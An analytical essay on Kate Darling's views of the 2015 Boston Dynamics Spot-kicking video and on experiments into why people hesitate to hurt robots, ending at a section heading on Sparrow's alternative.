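# Kate Darling on the Boston Dynamics robot-kicking videos and the ethics of robot abuse

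## The 2015 Spot video and what Darling said about it

In February 2015 Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company that Google then owned, posted a YouTube video introducing Spot, a four-legged robot built like a large dog. In the video, employees kick the robot to show that it can keep its balance. Many viewers found this hard to watch, and some called it cruel. Kate Darling, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studied how people treat robots, discussed the video several times over the following years. She wants to know how violence toward lifelike machines affects the people who commit or watch it, and she considers the question open. She does not think the kicks hurt Spot, or that any current robot can feel anything.

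Researchers use the term "robot abuse" for hitting, kicking, obstructing or insulting a robot. The term describes the person's behavior and does not imply that the robot suffers.

### Why the engineers kicked it

Spot weighs 160 pounds (73 kg) and runs on a battery. Early in the video, it is walking down an office corridor when a man steps out and kicks it in the side. The robot lurches, scrambles for footing, and within a few steps is walking normally again. An employee kicks it again outdoors, and it recovers the same way. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) described the staff as "gleefully smiling" while Spot caught its balance. Most of the remaining footage is ordinary demonstration, with Spot on stairs and rocky slopes. The Independent's *Robot dog* noted that the video ends with a message saying no robots were harmed during filming, so the company seems to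 have expected that some viewers would object to the kicking.

A kick is a rather severe test of a robot's balance, and it is easier to arrange than the loose stones or patches of ice that would disturb the robot outside the laboratory. A four-legged robot that creeps along can keep three feet on the ground and its weight above them, but a trotting robot stays up by putting each foot down where it will catch the moving body. A shove from the side gives the body extra sideways speed, so the next planned foothold is in the wrong place. The sensors have to register the tilt and drift, the control software has to compute a new foothold farther out in the direction of the fall, and the leg has to reach it before the robot goes over.

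Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, told CNN that the footage showed "quite an impressive test", because a robot usually falls over after a kick like that. Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* (2015) reprinted his remarks. Woollaston (2015), writing for MailOnline, pointed out that employees had already kicked BigDog, Spot's larger predecessor, in a 2008 video.

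A real dog that is shoved also has to regain its balance on four legs, and it staggers, throws a leg out wide and scrambles. Spot's recovery looks like an animal's because it is a good recovery, and the engineers did not have to add a show of distress to get that effect. The Independent attributed a brief moment when Spot "seems to cower" to the balancing mechanism combined with the viewer's own projection. The recovery impressed roboticists, but at least one viewer found it painful to watch. That viewer, commenting under Boing Boing's *People love kicking robotic dogs*, reported a strong response to the kicks, "especially seeing it scramble to recover", and a stronger one than the old BigDog videos had produced.

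### The reaction

The first coverage was friendly. On February 9, a public radio blogger wrote in NHPR's *A Robot That Just Won't Quit Even When It's Kicked* (2015) that the video had "left us wowed". By the next day, CNNMoney had found Reddit users who thought it "rude". One of them knew Spot was not sentient but still expected to feel "a twinge of guilt after kicking it".

CNN followed on February 13 with an article by Phoebe Parke headlined "Is It Cruel to Kick a Robot Dog?" *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) reproduces some of the tweets she collected. On February 10, one person told the company to "stop kicking those poor robots". A day later, another wrote that they thought robots were cool but felt sorry for this one because it "looked so dog-like."

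People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) also issued a statement, saying that it deals with real animal abuse every day and "won't lose sleep over this incident". The group added that kicking a robot is far better than kicking a dog, but that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate".

Plenty of people thought all of this was silly. Woollaston quoted Twitter users who asked whether it was cruel to kick a hammer, a rock or a cardboard box, and one who wrote that a dog "feels, breathes, and remembers" while a robot is "a piece of sheet metal". The Register's *NERDS KICK PUPPY 'bot in brutal attack* (2015) described "yowls of not-so-serious outrage", and some of the outrage was certainly a joke. It is hard to say how much was sincere, because the press evidence consists of individual posts that journalists picked out, and several of the same posts appear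 in more than one outlet. The posts show that some viewers minded, but not how many. Küster and colleagues class the episode as anecdotal evidence.

On the ethics of kicking Spot, Sharkey told CNN, "The only way it's unethical is if the robot could feel pain." MailOnline printed that sentence without the warning that followed, which made him sound like one more person telling the public to calm down. He had gone on to say that philosophers who thought animals were clockwork still urged people to be kind to them, and that someone who treats a lifelike thing cruelly becomes more likely to treat a living thing that way. This prediction is testable, but he offered no evidence for it in the remarks that Hot Air reprinted.

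CNN also quoted the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, according to his website (Coeckelbergh, 2015). In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) later argued that two standard moral theories don't support viewers' sense that something is wrong with kicking Spot. Traditional moral rules concern the treatment of humans, so they don't forbid kicking a machine. Theories that judge an act by its consequences give no reason to object either, because the machine feels nothing. He thinks virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express and form, does better. On this view, a person who repeatedly mistreats robots becomes a worse person, whether or not any human or animal is harmed as a result.

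Coeckelbergh likes the argument that kicking robots spoils a person's character, partly because it seems to need no proof that violence carries over from robots to people. But the argument still makes a claim about what kicking robots does to people, and someone could ask for evidence of that too. His own complaint is that it leaves the robot out altogether. He prefers to treat moral standing less as a conclusion people draw from a thing's properties and more as something that grows out of how they meet it, talk about it and live with it.

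Boston Dynamics kept making such videos. In February 2016 it released one in which a man pushed Atlas, its humanoid robot, around with a hockey stick. Darrow (2016), in *Robot Lovers Say ‘Stop the Abuse!’*, reported that it caused another stir on social media. By then people were jokingly calling this "robot bullying", and Digital Trends reminded readers that the pushing served to show what the robot could do.

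### Darling and anthropomorphism

Darling came to robots from law and economics. According to the MIT Media Lab's profile page *Kate Darling*, she graduated from law school, earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich, worked on the economic incentives in copyright and patent systems, and taught a robot ethics course at Harvard Law School with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

Darling's interest in people's feelings for robots began with a Pleo, a robotic baby dinosaur with a tilt sensor, which she bought in 2008. In *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, Darling (2021) describes urging a friend to hold it up by the tail to see what it would do. It squirmed and whimpered louder and louder until she asked him to put it down, and then she petted it to make it feel better. She knew it was programmed to respond this way, and felt embarrassed. She later studied reactions like her own in a workshop with Pleos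 and a laboratory experiment with simpler robots.

What happened to her is called anthropomorphism, which means attributing human or animal qualities, such as feelings and intentions, to something that may lack them. Sharkey also mentioned it to CNN, adding that designers have exploited it for years, for instance in cars that resemble animals. In *Do we love robots more than animals?*, an essay for the British animal charity RSPCA, Darling attributes much of it to movement. She argues that people are biologically inclined to see an agent behind anything that moves by itself, even a geometric shape on a screen. She adds that more than 80 percent of Roombas, which are disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaners on wheels, have names. Spot walks on four legs, so it moves more like an animal than a Roomba does.

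Anthropomorphism in this sense does not require a false belief. The Twitter users who mocked upset viewers with talk of hammers and rocks assumed that those viewers misunderstood what a robot is. Perhaps some did, but the Reddit user who felt a twinge of guilt already knew, and so did Darling with her dinosaur. The mockers are right, though, that feeling sorry for a machine does not prove that anyone has wronged it, and Darling has never said that it does.

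### What Darling made of the outrage

In July 2015, five months after the video, Darling discussed it in Lalji's interview for YES! Magazine, *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* The subject came up through a discussion of soldiers' attachment to bomb-disposal robots. Darling thought this attachment dangerous because a soldier should not hesitate to send such a robot to its destruction. Describing the robots in impersonal terms might help a little, but she considered their movement "the big driver" of the emotional response and doubted that anyone could do much about it. Making robots look less like animals also has a drawback, since evolution has made animal bodies a very good model for getting around in the world.

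She then brought up Spot as a sign that the public was catching up with her. People used to think she was "completely crazy", she told Lalji, and now her research was getting attention. She said of the outrage over the kicks, "People are realizing that they feel for these robots." They were also starting to wonder what life would be like with such machines everywhere, though she still wished they would talk about it seriously. Her remarks were about viewers, and in the interview she did not scold the engineers or endorse the claim that Spot had suffered abuse in any sense that would matter to Spot. She said she was interested in finding out what it would mean for a person to brutalize a very lifelike robot.

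The next month she gave a talk at a conference in Sweden. The organisers' page for it, Darling (2015), *Robots and Humans*, has a line from her at the top: "Robot ethics is about humans." At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2017, she made the point as a joke, saying that we need to work out "what happens to us if we kick the robots" rather than worry about robots learning to kick us. MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature*, a report on the talk, uses the Spot video and PETA's statement to explain the line. Near the end, a small robot rolled onto the stage to tell her she had five minutes left. The audience cooed at it, and Darling, whose talk had been about the hazards of responding to robots this way, knelt down and patted its head.

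Darling returns to the video in *The New Breed* (2021, paperback 2022), which has a chapter titled "Don't Kick the Robot". In the excerpt that the website Built In published, she brings up Spot as she turns from feelings to law and asks whether empathy for robots could lead people to grant them rights. She is drier about the uproar than she was in 2015, calling it a "supposed scandal" and mentioning memes that used slow-motion footage of the kicks to promote robot rights. She also writes that PETA did not take the matter seriously and "wasn't interested in this question". This is a little unfair to PETA, because she includes its comment about not losing sleep but omits its point that reasonable people find such violence inappropriate, which is close to her own concern.

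In her RSPCA essay, from about the same time, Darling also uses the video to argue that we should be treating animals much better. She writes that robots "suffer no differently from a kitchen blender". If viewers can still feel for Spot while the world kills about a trillion fish a year, she argues, then people's sympathy must follow lifelike cues more than any real capacity to suffer. Of the lessons she has drawn from the episode, this one depends least on how kicking robots affects anyone, because it requires only that people respond to those cues.

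### Her later post and its link to Boston Dynamics

Darling has since worked for an organisation with close ties to Boston Dynamics, the company that made the video. On September 26, 2023, The AI Institute (2023) announced that it had hired her from the MIT Media Lab to lead its research on ethics and societal impact. The institute is separate from Boston Dynamics, but Boston Dynamics and its majority owner, Hyundai Motor Group, initially invested more than $400 million in it, and Boston Dynamics founder Marc Raibert runs it. Boston Dynamics has also announced a partnership with the institute to work on Atlas. The institute was first called the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, then The AI Institute, and is now the Robotics and AI Institute, or RAI Institute. Darling's website still used the original name in 2024.

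How long she held the post is less clear. In 2024 her website listed positions at both MIT and the institute, while the Media Lab now lists her as a former research scientist. She is not among the eight people on RAI Institute's *The Team*, a leadership page from 2025, but the page covers only senior management, so she may still lead the ethics group.

Darling's remarks on Spot from 2015, 2017 and 2021 predate the appointment, so her employer can't explain their mildness toward the engineers. The connection is relevant to anything she has said about the company's robots since September 2023.

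## Experiments on why robot abuse disturbs people

### The Pleo workshop

In about 2013, Darling made her first attempt to see what people do when told to hurt a robot. She ran the exercise, which was closer to theatre than to research, with Hannes Gassert, an organiser of the Lift conference in Geneva. Darling writes in *The New Breed* that about 30 conference-goers split into five groups, each with a Pleo, the robotic baby dinosaur whose whimpering had upset her at home. They named the robots and dressed them in pipe cleaners and construction paper for a fashion show. After 45 minutes, the organisers had everyone leash the dinosaurs to the table legs and go for coffee.

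When people came back, Darling and Gassert announced that the robots had tried to escape and needed corporal punishment. The participants protested, or tapped the robots softly on the back. One person took out her robot's batteries and sheepishly explained that she wanted to spare it the pain. Then the organisers uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. They had planned to watch how opinion shifted as the violence escalated, and had expected some people to shrug and say it was only a toy, but nobody did. A woman who agreed to hammer another team's Pleo to save her own stopped mid-swing and petted it instead. A man took the hatchet to his own group's robot only after Darling and Gassert threatened to destroy all five.

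Afterwards everyone agreed that a Pleo is an unfeeling machine, and most thought that legal protection for robots would be ridiculous. A mistaken belief about what the robots could feel therefore does not explain the refusals, but many other things might, and Darling herself writes that the workshop "wasn't science". Anyone who struck a Pleo had to do so in front of people who had spent most of an hour cooing at it. Pleos are also expensive, though Darling doubts that the price mattered. There was a lot of giggling too, and some participants may have been playing along.

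### Striking a Hexbug

To get a more reliable answer, Darling set up a laboratory experiment with Palash Nandy, then a master's student at MIT, and the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal. They used the Hexbug Nano, a toy about the size of a toothbrush head that scuttles like an insect. In *How Strong Is The Human-Robot Bond?*, a 2018 Science Friday radio interview, Darling said they chose it because if even something like a cockroach produced an effect, the effect might mean something.

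For *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (2015), Darling, Nandy and Breazeal recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and did not tell them that they would have to hit anything. Each person watched a Hexbug in a small enclosure, where it either moved around or sat still. Some then read a slip of paper introducing "Frank", who was friendly, easily distracted and fond of the color red. Others read that "this object" had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. A control group read nothing. The three story conditions and two movement conditions made six groups of 16 to 18 people.

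The experimenter then brought out a hidden mallet, put it in the participant's dominant hand and told them to strike. The researchers used video to time the gap between the end of the instruction and the blow. If someone refused, the researchers recorded a time one second longer than the longest hesitation measured.

People who had read no story hesitated for an average of 3.53 seconds, compared with 5.44 seconds for those who had read about Frank and 6.06 for those who had read about the object that got out of the building. Both increases were barely statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.045 and 0.047 on one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed test would roughly double those values and put both above the conventional cutoff of 0.05.

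People may hesitate before hitting a robot because they feel for it, worry about breaking lab property, or are surprised at the request. Darling and her colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by measuring empathic concern, a person's lasting tendency to feel compassion for others, with a standard psychological questionnaire that participants filled in after the experiment. If compassion causes the hesitation, more compassionate people should hesitate longer. Participants in the upper half for empathic concern did, averaging 6.39 seconds against 3.55 for the lower half. This result is more reliable than the story effect because it remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing three personality scales. The other two scales measured how readily people identify with fictional characters and how distressed they get when bad things happen to others, and neither made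 a significant difference.

That is decent evidence that people hesitated partly because they felt for the robot. It isn't conclusive, because people who care more about others may also take more care with other people's belongings.

Darling has sometimes described the results more strongly than the paper does. She told Lalji in 2015 that the team could essentially tell from people's interactions with the robots whether they had high or low empathic tendencies. Among people who had seen a motionless robot and read a story, the correlation between empathic concern and hesitation was 0.37, far too weak to sort individuals. Among those who had seen a motionless robot and read nothing, it was slightly negative. In her book she writes that empathic people hesitated more "especially when we personified the Hexbug with a name". But the researchers pooled the two stories for that analysis, and people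 paused, if anything, slightly longer over the nameless "object" than over Frank. The Science Friday transcript has her saying that people with *low* empathic concern hesitated more, which is the reverse of what the team found and presumably a slip.

### Did movement matter?

Darling had already finished this experiment when she told Lalji that movement was the big driver, and its results do not support her. People who had watched the Hexbug move hesitated for 4.84 seconds on average and people who had watched it sit still for 5.13, a difference well within chance. The averages hide something, though:

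| Mean hesitation | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Robot seen moving | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |
| Robot seen motionless | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |

People given no story hesitated longer if they had seen the robot move, as Darling would expect, but people given a story hesitated longer if they had seen it sit still. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they cancel out in the overall averages. The only clear contrast is in the table's bottom row, where people given a story paused much longer than those given none before striking a robot that had never moved.

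Darling and colleagues offer two explanations. The scuttling may have charmed some people but made others more eager to swing the mallet, since several participants mentioned disliking cockroaches or bugs. Alternatively, the stories may have raised expectations that the toy's very simple movements didn't meet. Darling also told Lalji that most people dislike or hate cockroaches, which "can mess up the results".

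Her remark about movement was only an opinion, and one small experiment with a toy insect doesn't refute it. The Hexbug moved before anyone raised a mallet, but a magnet held it in place for the blow. Nobody saw it stagger and recover, which is what upset at least one viewer of the Spot video.

### Feeling sorry and doing it anyway

People can feel bad about hurting a robot and still do it. *Robot Abuse* (Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues, 2005) reported a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. Milgram had told participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for each mistake. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in growing pain. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes the robot version more fully. Twenty students and employees at the Technical University of Eindhoven taught word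 combinations to a robot that could make facial expressions and shake its arms. As the voltage rose, the robot begged them to stop and complained that the shocks hurt. The experimenter urged participants who wanted to quit to continue, up to three times.

All 20 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 percent in the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied. Bartneck and Hu concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other people. That is surely true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it, because they ran no condition with a person in the robot's place and instead compared their results with figures Milgram had published decades earlier. And because every participant went to the maximum, the experiment could not show differences in reluctance between them. Bartneck and Hu write that participants showed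 compassion for the robot but that the urging was always enough to keep them going.

In a follow-up, they had 25 students play with a small light-seeking robot and then told them to "kill" it with a hammer. The robots that were bad at following a flashlight took about three times as many blows as the good ones. This is hard to interpret, because a single hard blow might be a sign of indifference or a mercy killing. Bartneck and Hu had also wanted to time people's hesitation, but a camera fault lost the sound for two thirds of the sessions. Several students said they felt bad, and one protested that "the robot is innocent". Almost everyone on the surviving recordings giggled or laughed, much as the people in Darling's workshop had.

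In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) point out a more basic problem with such experiments. Researchers who order people to destroy a cheap, simple robot may be measuring obedience rather than abuse. The objection also applies to the Hexbug experiment, where a long pause before the blow shows some reluctance but not whether the person would ever have hit the toy unprompted.

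In a study published in 2013, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues showed people videos of someone either "torturing" a Pleo or being nice to it, instead of ordering them to do harm. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reports that the 40 volunteers became physically agitated during the abusive video, in which the dinosaur cried and made choking noises, and that they described negative feelings afterwards. The researchers also put 14 people in a brain scanner and found similar responses to affection toward a robot and affection toward a human. Because this result concerns affection, it does not show that people react to a robot's abuse as they would to a person's.

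Measuring bodily arousal is useful because it doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit, and some people would be embarrassed to admit pitying a toy. But it can't identify the emotion, and choking noises are unpleasant whoever makes them. The questionnaires help with this, since viewers reported concern for the robot and anger at the person hurting it. Darling and colleagues add that people's reactions in the video study were associated with their tendency to identify with fictional characters, whereas hesitation in their own experiment was associated with empathic concern. They wonder whether people respond to a robot on a screen with a different kind of empathy than to one on the table in front of them. That would matter for the Spot video, which people also saw on a screen, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

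I think the results of the torture-video and robot-shock experiments are compatible, although they can look like opposites. People can be upset when they watch a video and have nothing to decide, but being upset doesn't necessarily stop participants from giving shocks under pressure.

Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes more recent tests, done at the Dutch university as part of Marieke Wieringa's PhD thesis. In one test, participants could either do a boring task or shake a robot, and the longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Wieringa says most people had no problem shaking a silent robot but chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds. Pity for a robot may therefore be strong enough to make people put up with a boring task, even if it is too weak to make them defy an insistent experimenter.

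News coverage of the shaking tests is based on the thesis, which heise online's *Study* described as previously unpublished. The university's account omits how many people took part and how many of them chose the task, so the size of the effect is unclear. Wieringa's 2024 journal article on harm to robots reports different experiments, none of which involved shaking.

### How wrong people think it is

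Küster and colleagues tested reactions to Boston Dynamics' videos. They paid 160 people online to watch one of five YouTube clips and answer questions about it. Two clips showed Spot and the humanoid Atlas demonstrating their abilities. Two others showed people interfering with the same robots, for instance by hitting them with a hockey stick. The fifth showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner.

Participants who saw a harm clip rated the human's behavior from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right). Harm to Atlas averaged 3.13 and harm to Spot 3.91, just below the midpoint of 4. The difference between the robots was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for participants' gender.

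This is much milder than the outrage of 2015. The most likely explanation is that the press had quoted people who chose to post, whereas Küster and colleagues asked everyone who watched, including people who saw an engineer testing a machine and were not bothered. An average near the midpoint can also hide a minority who were quite upset.

The researchers had expected harm to make people see more of a mind in the robots, but participants rated the harmed Spot as less conscious than the unharmed one. The clips also differed in other ways. The unharmed Spot opened a door, and Küster and colleagues suspect that this unexpectedly humanlike feat impressed people. The clips ranged in length from 46 seconds to well over two minutes. So the result does not show that watching someone mistreat a robot makes it seem less conscious.

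Küster and colleagues also measured moral patiency, the status of a being that can be wronged, by asking whether the robot should be treated with compassion and fairness and whether it deserved protection. The harmed Atlas scored higher than both the unharmed Atlas and the harmed Spot, even though people did not think Atlas especially conscious. People also rated the robots' capacity for pain close to the bottom of the scale. They can apparently want to protect a robot without believing that it feels anything, as Darling did with her Pleo.

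Bartneck and Keijsers used much better-matched footage. In 2019 the video studio Corridor Digital released a parody in which engineers torment an Atlas robot until it fights back. The robot was computer-generated and copied the movements of a human actor, so the studio also had footage of the same abuse with a human victim. The researchers cut both versions into 14 clips of abuse and two of the victim hitting back. They excluded people who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic, which left 127 participants, each of whom saw either the human or the robot.

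On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required), viewers rated abuse of the human 2.40 on average and abuse of the robot 2.53, which was not a significant difference. But they rated hitting back as less acceptable for the robot (2.99) than for the human (3.74), and this gap was statistically explained in full by their seeing the robot's violence as more abusive. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people grant robots protection from harm but not a right of self-defense, much as they do with animals. Viewers may also have found a violent robot more frightening after decades of films about robot uprisings.

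Participants may have been condemning bullying itself, whoever the victim was, so the near-identical scores for abuse do not show that people value robots and humans equally. Bartneck and Keijsers think anthropomorphism is a more likely explanation, because a general dislike of violence should also have produced equal scores for hitting back. Their argument doesn't quite follow, since someone can dislike all bullying and also be especially wary of violent robots. Ratings like these also record what people say about an act when asked, which may have little to do with whether they would hit a robot themselves.

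In two experiments reported in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) had 429 and 677 people read short stories about a robot called George. In some versions, a Dr. Richardson regularly oils George's circuits; in others, he stabs a scalpel into its sensors. Readers of the stabbing versions agreed slightly more that George could feel pain, although on average they still disagreed. In the second experiment, when George had no emotional abilities, the average pain rating on a seven-point scale was 1.34 for the oiling version and 1.57 for the stabbing version.

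The more pain readers saw in George, the more of a mind they thought it had in general. But among readers who saw the same amount of pain, those who had read about the stabbing thought George had less of a mind. These two effects cancelled out, so reading about the stabbing made no overall difference. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people may react to the harm automatically and then talk themselves out of that reaction, though their data can't show whether this is what happens.

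Readers also thought the Dr. Richardson who stabbed George was a less kind and helpful person in general than the one who oiled it. But the stories gave them other reasons to dislike him, since he acted out of envy in one experiment and boredom in the other. Their low opinion of him is also not evidence that people who attack robots treat others worse. To test that, researchers would have to observe how participants later behave toward people or animals, which none of these experiments did.

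## Darling's argument that violence toward robots may change people

Darling used the Hexbugs to test whether people feel for robots. By her 2018 TED talk, *Why we have an emotional connection to robots*, she was asking a different question: "Can robots change people's empathy?" She worries about desensitization, in which repeatedly seeing or committing violence weakens a person's emotional response to it. She said a child who kicks a robotic dog might become more likely to kick a real one, and she thinks the question applies to adults too.

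She has made the argument in pieces, across a paper, a book and several talks and interviews. Put together, it runs:

1. People respond to lifelike robots as if they were alive, even when they know better.
2. People who are violent toward animals are often cruel to people too.
3. Violence toward lifelike robots might therefore weaken people's restraint toward animals and other people.
4. If it does, society has a reason to discourage it, possibly by law.

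The "might" is Darling's own.

### Treating robots as if they were alive

The argument goes back to *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, a paper that Darling presented at a robot law conference in Miami in April 2012, almost three years before the Spot video. Darling (2012) asked whether people's tendency to project emotions onto robots could lead to giving robots limited legal protection. In a shorter version for IEEE Spectrum magazine, she gave examples of this tendency. The US military once tested a mine-clearing robot, built like a stick insect, that lost a leg each time it stepped on a mine and then dragged itself onward. The colonel in charge called off the test because he found it inhumane. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, reported putting it out of the room while they changed clothes.

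Her book also describes an informal test by the hosts of the radio show Radiolab, who asked six children aged about seven or eight to hold three things upside down. The children held a Barbie doll until their arms got tired, after about five minutes. They held a live hamster for eight seconds on average. They held a Furby, a furry talking toy that says "Me scared!" when upside down, for about a minute. "It's a toy and all that, but still...." one child explained.

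The six children in the radio studio treated the Furby as something between a doll and a hamster, though so small a group is weak evidence. Darling similarly told Lalji that people respond to robots as though they were "in between an object and an animal". So "as if they were alive" is a little too strong. This matters because the less people see a robot as an animal, the less reason there is to expect that hitting it will affect how they treat animals.

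### Kant's dog

Darling's argument rests on an indirect duty, which is a duty to treat a thing well because of what mistreating it does to people, not for the thing's own sake. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant thought people had such duties toward animals. In his view, only rational beings have moral standing, so a man who shoots a dog that can no longer work does not wrong the dog. But he damages his own humanity, because someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

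Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, reduces this argument to two premises. The first is that people who regularly treat animals badly become more likely to treat humans badly. The second is that people ought to avoid things that make them more likely to treat humans badly. It follows that they ought not to treat animals badly. Because the first premise is about regular mistreatment, it gives no reason to object to a single kick in the Spot video.

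In her IEEE Spectrum article, Darling wrote that Kant's argument "logically extends to the treatment of robotic companions". That doesn't follow automatically, because Kant's first premise is a prediction about behavior, and whether it holds for robots depends on why it holds for animals, if it does. On Flattery's reading, animals matter because they can feel pleasure and pain, as humans can. Someone who beats a dog then has to get used to ignoring real suffering, which nobody who kicks Spot has to do. In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020), the philosopher Robert Sparrow, of Monash University, writes instead that the worry arises because a hurt animal moves and sounds like a hurt person. If he is right, a robot that staggers and whimpers might raise the same worry. Coeckelbergh, in a 2021 reply to Sparrow, likewise takes the argument to require only that people's habits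 toward robots be similar enough to their habits toward humans.

Darling's most convincing example involves small children. She writes that parents intervene when a toddler kicks a robotic pet partly because the toy is expensive, but also because the child could easily equate kicking it with kicking a cat or another child. Small children do get confused when asked whether a robot feels pain. She suggests that for adults, the line between alive and lifelike may be "muddled enough in our subconscious" to justify the same caution. Her evidence is that adults get upset, for instance over a story about someone throwing an AIBO into a garbage can. This shows that adults feel for robots, but it doesn't show that an adult who stopped feeling for robots would also stop feeling for dogs.

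### Animal abuse and family violence

In 2015 Darling told Lalji that in most US states, animal abuse in a household with children automatically triggers a child-abuse investigation. She reasoned that if people who are violent toward animals may also be violent toward children, the same might be true of people who are violent toward robots. When someone is violent toward a robot at home, she concluded, it may be worth checking on any pets and children there.

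Darling is more careful about the law in *The New Breed*, where she writes that "many" states require social workers, vets and doctors to report animal abuse, and that these reports trigger child-abuse investigations. She traces the connection to Henry Bergh, who founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals and later campaigned against cruelty to children. Around the turn of the twentieth century, more than half of all organizations against animal cruelty also campaigned against cruelty to children. A 2018 federal law helps house the pets of domestic violence survivors, because abusive partners may hurt or kill pets left behind.

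None of this shows that hurting animals makes people crueler. A violent man may hit the dog and the children for the same reason, so removing the dog would leave the children in just as much danger. Or he may hurt the dog to frighten his family, in which case the cruelty toward the family came first. In both cases, investigators would find animal abuse and child abuse in the same homes, and a vet who reported the injured dog would be helping the children. So the reporting laws make sense even if cruelty to animals has no effect on anyone's character.

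Darling concedes in the book that animal abuse "could just be an indicator" and that research on whether children who abuse animals become more violent is mixed.

Some of Darling's own remarks also treat robot abuse as an indicator. Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) reports that she asked whether mistreating a social robot could be an early sign of an abusive personality, and her advice about watching a robot abuser's children relies on the same idea. Robot abuse would only need to correlate with cruelty to serve as an indicator. The figures on animal abuse can't establish this correlation, because the people who hit robots may not be the people who hit dogs. The Hexbug experiment comes closest, but it linked hesitation to a questionnaire score, not to cruelty.

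A ban on robot abuse can prevent violence only if the abuse itself makes people more violent, so justifying the ban on those grounds requires evidence of that effect. If the abuse is merely a symptom of existing violent tendencies, a ban would protect nobody and might hide a useful warning sign.

### Outlet or training

Violence toward robots may instead release aggression harmlessly and so spare people and animals, an idea known as the outlet hypothesis. In the TED talk, Darling asked whether violence toward lifelike robots is "a healthy outlet for violent behavior" or "training our cruelty muscles", and answered, "We don't know". The muscle metaphor came from Charlie Brooker, creator of the television series *Black Mirror*, who used it to finish her sentence when the two were discussing the subject.

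She gave the same answer in 2020 on Lex Fridman's podcast, in the episode *Kate Darling: Social Robotics*. Playing devil's advocate, she said it might be great for someone with abusive tendencies to have a robot to scream at instead of a person, but added that "we just don't know whether that's true". On desensitization more broadly, she said that "we don't have any evidence at all yet".

Press reports can make Darling sound more definite, or at least more specific. In MIT Media Lab's account of her 2017 Aspen talk, the reporter asks whether kicking a robot like Spot could desensitize people and make them more likely to kick their real dogs at home. The reporter also calls the outlet idea "the Westworld hypothesis", after the television series in which guests at a theme park attack humanlike robots. Both passages are in the reporter's words, and the account's only quotation from Darling on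 this subject is her joke about kicking robots.

Darling told Fridman that empathy is "a muscle that you can train" and that people should be training it, on robots among other things. If being kind to robots makes people kinder, it would be odd if being cruel to them had no effect. She could reply that kindness and cruelty work differently, but she would need evidence for that too. Her "we don't know" about cruelty is easier to defend than her confidence about kindness.

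Believers in the outlet hypothesis have this problem too. As Sparrow points out, they also think that what people do to robots changes what they do elsewhere, but they expect the opposite change. Both effects could also occur, in different people. Screaming at a robot might help an angry man who would otherwise have screamed at his wife, while someone who had never screamed at anyone might pick up the habit.

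### The comparison with video games

Darling told her TED audience that this was "the violent video games question" on a completely new level. The comparison is natural because players have spent decades hurting lifelike things that feel nothing, but it gives her argument limited support. She described the research to Fridman as "sort of inconclusive" and said society seems to have decided that people can compartmentalize, so that running over characters in a game doesn't necessarily lead to doing it in real life. Many places restrict violent games for children, but she wasn't sure any real evidence supported this caution.

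Sparrow sounds more exasperated when he surveys the dispute as it stood in 2020. He calls the question of whether enjoying fantasies shapes behavior "massively and bizarrely controversial" and describes two camps that scorn each other. Many social psychologists consider it obvious that violent media make people more violent. Many scholars of games and culture see little or no evidence of this and stress that media violence has no visible effect on national rates of violent crime. Each side can cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Sparrow lists a 2016 review by Brad Bushman for the first camp and a 2009 review by Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn for the second.

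The two sides may be contradicting each other less than they think. Bushman's review concerns hostile appraisals, meaning how readily people see hostility in what others do, and a person can become more suspicious without hitting anyone. A small effect on many players might also not show up in crime statistics, which depend on many other things. Even so, anyone who uses video games as evidence that robot abuse leads to violence can cite at most a disputed effect that may be small.

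In *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, a 2023 popular article for Monash Lens, Sparrow went further and wrote that the argument "often doesn't bear out in real life". As an example, he called the claim about video games "highly contested", which is a weaker point. He conceded that the argument has some appeal, since the advertising industry depends on representations changing what people do.

Darling replies that robots are physically present. She told Fridman that a lot of research shows people respond more viscerally to something in their physical space than to something on a screen, so the reassuring view of video games may not apply to robots. That is a good reason to ask the question again, which is all she claimed, but the answer is still open. A stronger reaction could make hitting a robot better practice for cruelty, or it could make people stop sooner, as almost everyone at the Pleo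 workshop did.

Her reply also limits how far her argument applies to the Spot video. Millions of people saw the kicks on YouTube, but only a few employees kicked the robot. If robots are different because they are physically present, then watching the video is closer to playing a violent game than to kicking a robot, and her concern applies mainly to people who have a robot in front of them.

### Sparrow's alternative

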